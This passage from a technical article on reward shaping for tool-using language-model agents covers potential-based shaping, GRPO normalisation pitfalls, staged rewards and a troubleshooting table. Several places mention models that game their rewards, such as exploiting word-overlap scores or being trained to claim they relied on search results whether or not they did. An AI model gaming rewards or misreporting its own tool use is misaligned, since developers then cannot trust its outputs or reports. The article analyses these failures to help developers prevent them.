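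Several rewards for tool use also score what the model writes about its calls. Long and colleagues' judge reads the reasoning before and after each call, and Proof-of-Use rewards statements about whether a result helped. After such training, a model's statement that it relied on a search result is weak evidence that it did, because the reward encourages such statements. Replacing the result and checking whether the answer changes is a better test, unless training also rewarded the model for passing it.

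## How to correct the reward or the training

The right repair for a decline in tool use depends on its cause. The developer has to change the reward to fix a wrong optimum, but for a training trap it makes more sense to change the starting model, the order of the rewards or the choice of tasks. In both cases, deleting the suspected reward term is worth trying first, as long as the policy can still learn without it.

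### Shaping that leaves the optimum unchanged

Some shaping terms can't change which policy is best. In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of them called potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds a reward for the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. For a language model agent, the state is the transcript so far. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the potential in this case may depend on the whole history, but the shaping must use the same discount factor as the task's rewards, and the potential must be zero once the rollout ends.

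The proof adds up the extra rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Those terms cancel, and the final potential is zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which for a language model is the task prompt. The agent doesn't choose its prompt, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

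In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove this version for tasks of limited length. They also prove that a bonus for a particular action can change the optimum.

#### A three-step example

Suppose an agent makes two searches and then answers. A program scores the evidence collected so far at 0 before the first search, 0.4 after it and 0.7 after the second. Rewards are not discounted, so $\gamma = 1$.

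| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Second search | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Answer, end of rollout | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | 0 |

An agent that answers immediately also gets a total of 0, and a pointless third search would add nothing. The bicycle agent from the first section would have gained nothing by circling, because it would have lost on the way back whatever it earned on the way out.

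The guarantee depends on subtracting the potential of 0.7 at the end of every rollout, including those that hit the call limit. If those rollouts kept their potential while rollouts that ended in an answer did not, an agent that is right less than 70% of the time with this evidence would get more reward by never answering.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) checked the theorem in a world with three states. The best policy stayed the same under four potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. Their figures imply that the final state kept its potential, because a constant potential of 1 lowered the value of the best policy from 0.90 to 0.71, whereas a final potential of zero would have lowered it to −0.10. Keeping the final potential did not change the best policy in their tests. But with a final potential of −2, an agent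 in the same world would do better to move back and forth between the first two states forever than to finish.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find it quickly. Hounwanou and colleagues point out that a poor potential can slow learning.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't prevent the policy from abandoning the tool early. In the first section's example of a training trap, direct answers earned 0.05 more than unskilled tool use. Shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so the gap remains and training still initially pushes the policy away from the tool. Shaping can help only indirectly, by making it easier for the policy to learn which calls were useful and so become skilled sooner.

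Potential-based shaping has no effect under ordinary GRPO, which gives each rollout a single total reward. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping shifts their rewards by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the shift exactly. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their advantages are still zero.

A developer has to credit each turn separately to get any benefit, but GRPO's normalisation can then undo the guarantee. Suppose every rollout in a group follows the pattern in the table and ends in a wrong answer. If the algorithm scores each turn by its own added reward and normalises all the turns together, the searches get advantages of +0.81 and +0.60, and the answer gets −1.41. Multiplying the potential by 0.01 would not change these advantages. Training would strongly discourage answering, even though the added rewards sum to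 zero.

Wang (2026) documents a similar collapse in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Qwen3 models did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and had to predict features of what they would see next. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. Over a whole episode, it could add or subtract at most 0.1, while completing the task earned a reward of 10.

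Every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under standard normalisation collapsed. The models predicted their observations perfectly but used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. In groups where every rollout failed, dividing by the standard deviation turned the small reward into advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. The advantages stayed about the same when Wang cut the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01.

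| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, groups with only failures dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |

The last two rows show that the repair stopped the reward from doing harm but did not make it useful. Annealing the weight to zero also failed when the schedule was slow, because the model's performance had begun to decline by the time the weight reached about 0.07. With a faster schedule, which ended while the model was still improving, the model finished at 40.1%.

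Wang's reward is not a strict test of the theorem, because the potential scored the policy's own predictions and did not return to zero at the end. But it does show that tightly limiting the total added reward gives no protection once the algorithm rescales the individual steps. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove a related result, that under this kind of normalisation the lower bound on the noise in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

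Wang also tried the predictions as a supervised training target instead of a reward. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.9% over three seeds, against about 47% for matched runs without this target. Predictions shuffled between situations worked just as well (61.8%), so the improvement didn't come from their content. With 8 billion parameters, two of the three runs collapsed to zero.

### Potentials for search agents

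For a search agent, a natural potential is the estimated likelihood of the right answer given the evidence so far. In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) reward each turn by how much it raises the log-likelihood a teacher model assigns to the right answer. They build this on potential-based shaping and describe the resulting guidance as policy-invariant, which is accurate if the teacher stays fixed and the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode.

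IGPO, the method whose search agent fell to one search per question in an earlier comparison, uses a similar signal with weaker guarantees. Its turn reward is the change in the probability that the policy itself gives to the true answer. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on IGPO, the last turn earns the outcome reward instead. The sum for a rollout is therefore

$$R + p_{T-1} - p_0$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward and $p_t$ is the probability of the true answer after turn $t$. Nothing takes back $p_{T-1}$ at the end, so a rollout with good evidence and a wrong answer keeps its bonus. This is arguably what a developer wants early in training, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

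*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a second model to write an answer from the evidence available after each search. The reward for each search is the resulting change in the answer's reward, so the method doesn't need to estimate probabilities. The turn rewards add up to the reward for answering with the final evidence minus the reward for answering with none, so they mostly divide the outcome among the turns. The method requires an extra answer for every search.

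The measured gains are modest. *IG-Search* (2026) applies an information-gain reward to the tokens of each search query. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.0% exact matches on seven question sets, 1.6 points above the best method that rewards only whole rollouts and 0.9 points above another step-level method. The model still received a training signal when every rollout failed, but each training step took about 6.4% longer.

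All these rewards need a known answer during training. For web agents, where progress is harder to score, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical. It openly gives up the guarantee of exact shaping to get a reward that is easier to learn from. This can be reasonable, but the developer then has to test whether the reward favors the wrong policy, because a proof can no longer rule that out.

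### Preventing early abandonment

When a policy stops using a tool because it uses it badly, it needs practice that earns reward. A curiosity bonus provides some practice by rewarding rare calls. The alternatives below change the policy's starting skills, the reward for partial success, or the training tasks.

#### Warm starts

Su and colleagues' zoom model needed a warm start that included recovery from mistakes, but the four models that Qian and colleagues trained did better without one. All four scored between 1.5 and 19 points higher on both tool-calling benchmarks.

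The warm-started models earned higher rewards during training because the supervised examples resembled the training tasks, but they did worse on the benchmarks. A developer who compared only the reward curves would have chosen the wrong model.

#### A floor under failed attempts

The reward can also be set higher for a failed attempt than for no attempt. *RetroAgent* (2026), which searches for ways to synthesise chemicals, gives −1.0 to a failed search and −1.5 to a rollout with no valid tool call. Its penalties for long searches apply only to successful rollouts, so a long failed search scores no lower than a short one.

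If a rollout with no valid call scores lower than a failed search, GRPO amplifies that gap in groups where every rollout fails, which encourages tool use. A single valid call is enough to avoid the lower score, though, so this prevents the agent from abandoning the tool completely but not from using it superficially.

#### Staged rewards

Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, reward simple abilities first and make harder rewards conditional on them. For short answers, their Progressive Reward Shaping uses

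$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{process}} + R_{\text{format}} & \text{if } R_{\text{process}} < 1 \\ R_{\text{process}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The process term of the reward is −1 if the software can't read one of the tool calls, 0 if it can read the calls but not the answer, and 1 if it can read everything. Correct tags add 0.1. The answer term, between 0 and 1, measures word overlap with the reference answer. For long answers, a judge model first checks the facts, because models learned to exploit overlap scores.

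With a plain right-or-wrong reward, about 60% of tasks in each batch gave no learning signal. The staged reward greatly reduced that share but improved accuracy only slightly. Average exact matches rose from 33.9% to 34.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 39.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For a 14-billion-parameter model on long answers, the reported average rose by only 0.45 points, although scores on all three query types rose by at least 1.6 points, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

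The formula could even give a model that often writes unreadable calls a strong incentive to stop using the tool. Taken literally, it gives a direct answer the full process reward, because a rollout with no calls has no unreadable ones. A rollout with one unreadable call gets two points less and also loses the answer reward. To prevent this, the full process reward should require at least one call on tasks that need the tool.

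Qian and colleagues tested how quickly the emphasis should move from format to correct calls. The table shows accuracy on the Berkeley function-calling test.

| Weighting | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, mostly correctness | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Fixed, equal | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Abrupt switch at step 30 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual shift | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

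The gradual shift beat the abrupt one for every model, but on average it was only slightly better than fixed weights that favoured correctness from the start. Abrupt changes can also work. Dong and colleagues' image model did well with one, perhaps because its first stage taught tool skill as well as format.

#### Choosing the tasks

Su, Zeng and colleagues also replace tasks that give no learning signal with repeats of more useful ones. They score each task $x$ by

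$$V_x = (R_{\max} - \mu_x)\,\sigma_x^2$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x^2$ are the mean and variance of its rewards and $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the batch. With a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate $p$, this becomes $p(1-p)^2$, which is highest when the policy solves the task a third of the time. To keep repeated tasks from dominating, they limit a task's total weight to 1.5 for two copies and below 2 for any number.

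With the same staged reward, this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of acceptable answers from 73.0% to 76.9%, but its pass rate on a check for made-up facts fell from 90.8% to 87.5%. The selection rule mattered, since filling the gaps with randomly chosen tasks under the same weight limit lowered the share of acceptable answers to 63.4%.

This score doesn't measure tool use. A question that the policy guesses correctly from memory a third of the time gets the highest value but teaches it nothing about calling the tool. To restore use of a tool, the developer should also select tasks on which rollouts with the tool do better than direct answers, much as Zheng and colleagues filtered their zoom questions. Difficulty weighting, as in EAPO, and fixed call budgets address the related problem of penalties that apply before the policy has learned to use the tool.

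### Several rewards in one group

Most shaped rewards have several terms, and developers usually add them up before GRPO normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this can erase the difference between earning one reward and earning two. Take two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, say for correct format and a correct call. If one rollout earns neither reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that different mixtures of rewards with the same total always produce the same advantage.

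Liu and colleagues' method normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises across the batch. Before that last step, the rollout that earned both rewards gets +1.41 and the one that earned only one gets +0.71. They tested it on Qian and colleagues' training data, with five runs per method. These are the averages for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
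|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with GRPO. Separate normalisation can't help when two equally weighted rewards give equal totals across a group, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does. One reward must then fall by exactly as much as the other rises, so the normalised values cancel.

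The third row conflicts with Wang's results, where dropping the division rescued training. Here it stopped the model from learning the format at all. Wang's small reward was for prediction, which distracted the model, and the division amplified it. In this experiment the small reward was for the format, which the model needed to learn, and the division probably kept the larger correctness reward from overwhelming it. The division is therefore worth removing when a harmful term dominates the groups without successes, but not as a general precaution.

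Normalising reward terms separately can also make a small penalty much larger. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and one of the right ones contains a failed call with a penalty of 0.02. Adding the terms before normalising gives that rollout an advantage of +0.97. Normalising them separately with equal weight gives it 1 − 2.65, or −1.65, which is lower than the −0.62 of a wrong answer without failed calls. The developer has to apply the small weight after normalising, which brings the advantage back to +0.95. Even then, the method can hurt performance. A version of it in Wang's experiments avoided the collapse but reached only 31.2%, well below the run without any prediction reward.

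Changing the weights often does little when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues gave a mathematics model one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often the model broke the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the rewards normalised separately, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for tool use is a bonus given only when the answer is right, which has the drawbacks described for the zoom models.

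### Outcome rewards or intermediate rewards

Developers disagree about whether to use intermediate rewards at all, and Yi and Song argue against them. They train a small controller that decides when a frozen language model should retrieve, call a tool, check or revise, and they reward only the quality of the final result. Useful checks still become more common in such training because they appear more often in successful attempts. Yi and Song track how often the controller calls for a check, but only for evaluation, so gaming that measure earns no reward. Final quality rose by 18.2 percentage points over the original setup on an adapted customer-service benchmark and by 10.0 points on coding.

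A more detailed reward can also lower an agent's performance. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), replacing a reward for the whole rollout with a language model's rating of each turn lowered the multi-turn score from 35.6 to 33.0 and left the other scores nearly unchanged. The method was crude because any positive rating made a turn more likely, even if the other rollouts did better. The result is therefore weak evidence against more careful designs.

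Qian and colleagues, by contrast, tested progressively less detailed rewards. When the policy earned credit only for getting every call exactly right, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 36.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 44.1% to 36.0% for Llama. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 1.6 points. Because they had split the training conversations into single steps with a known correct call for each, these results mainly support giving partial credit within a step. They are weaker evidence for rewarding the steps of a long rollout, where several routes might work.

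*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) tests that harder case. Its method, RLTR, trains a planner that only makes tool calls, while another model, which RLTR does not train, writes the answer. A judge model checks several times whether the calls have gathered everything the question needs. The reward is the average of these verdicts, minus penalties for repeated and faulty calls. Before reinforcement learning, the planner is trained on the best of several rollouts by a larger model.

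The comparison model was trained to do both jobs, with a judge's verdict on its final answer as the reward. That reward did not increase tool use, but RLTR did. On 855 Chinese questions that larger models could not answer without tools, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 51.6% correctly with RLTR and 45.2% with the answer reward. Most of this gain depended on the training algorithm, because RLTR reached only 47.4% with GRPO.

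Li and colleagues chose a setting where outcome rewards are weak. Most of their training questions had no reference answer, and on 925 rollouts the judge's verdicts matched human labels 65.3% of the time for answers and 74.6% of the time for whether the calls were complete. An outcome reward from a program that compares answers with a reference would be a much stronger baseline.

Differences between tasks therefore explain much of the disagreement. If a program can check the answer and the policy sometimes succeeds, an outcome reward is the better default, because every added term needs its own defence against gaming. If successes are too rare to learn from or nobody can check the answer, intermediate rewards may be the only workable signal. KG-R1 lost 13.3 points without its turn rewards, which suggests that they can be worth the risk. Intermediate rewards are safest when they check the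 content of a result against something the policy can't control, such as a reference answer.

### First remedies by symptom

The table gives the first thing to try for each pattern. Several symptoms can occur together, and the earlier checks for cause still apply.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calls fall to near zero, and rollouts forced to use the tool score worse than direct answers | Training trap: the policy lacks skill with the tool | Train on tasks that need the tool, with a warm start that includes recovery from errors if few calls work |
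| Calls fall to near zero only in runs with a penalty per call | The penalty started too early, or its target keeps falling | Use a fixed budget with slack, and delay the penalty until the policy is skilled |
| Many calls, but replacing their results doesn't change the answers | The reward pays for calling and not for what the call finds | Remove the bonus, or reward only evidence that matches a reference |
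| One safe call, then an answer from memory | A term rewards the share of calls that are valid or productive | Replace the share with a reward for progress that gives nothing for an empty call |
| Total reward rises while accuracy falls | Wrong optimum | Remove the term that is rising, or rewrite it as a potential that ends at zero |
| Calls stay frequent but fail more often | Wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens, so tool credit is negative | Give every rollout equal weight, or correct the credit directly as TACA does |
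| The software can no longer read the calls | Control tokens have become too probable, or training is unstable | Strengthen the KL penalty or interleave supervised examples |
| Changing a term's weight has no effect | Normalisation cancels the weight in groups with equal outcomes | Drop those groups, or limit the term after normalisation |
| Most groups give no learning signal | Tasks are too easy or too hard for the policy | Select tasks it solves some of the time, then consider partial credit |
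| An easy reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stalls | The easy term dominates the total | Pay the easy reward only when the answer is right |
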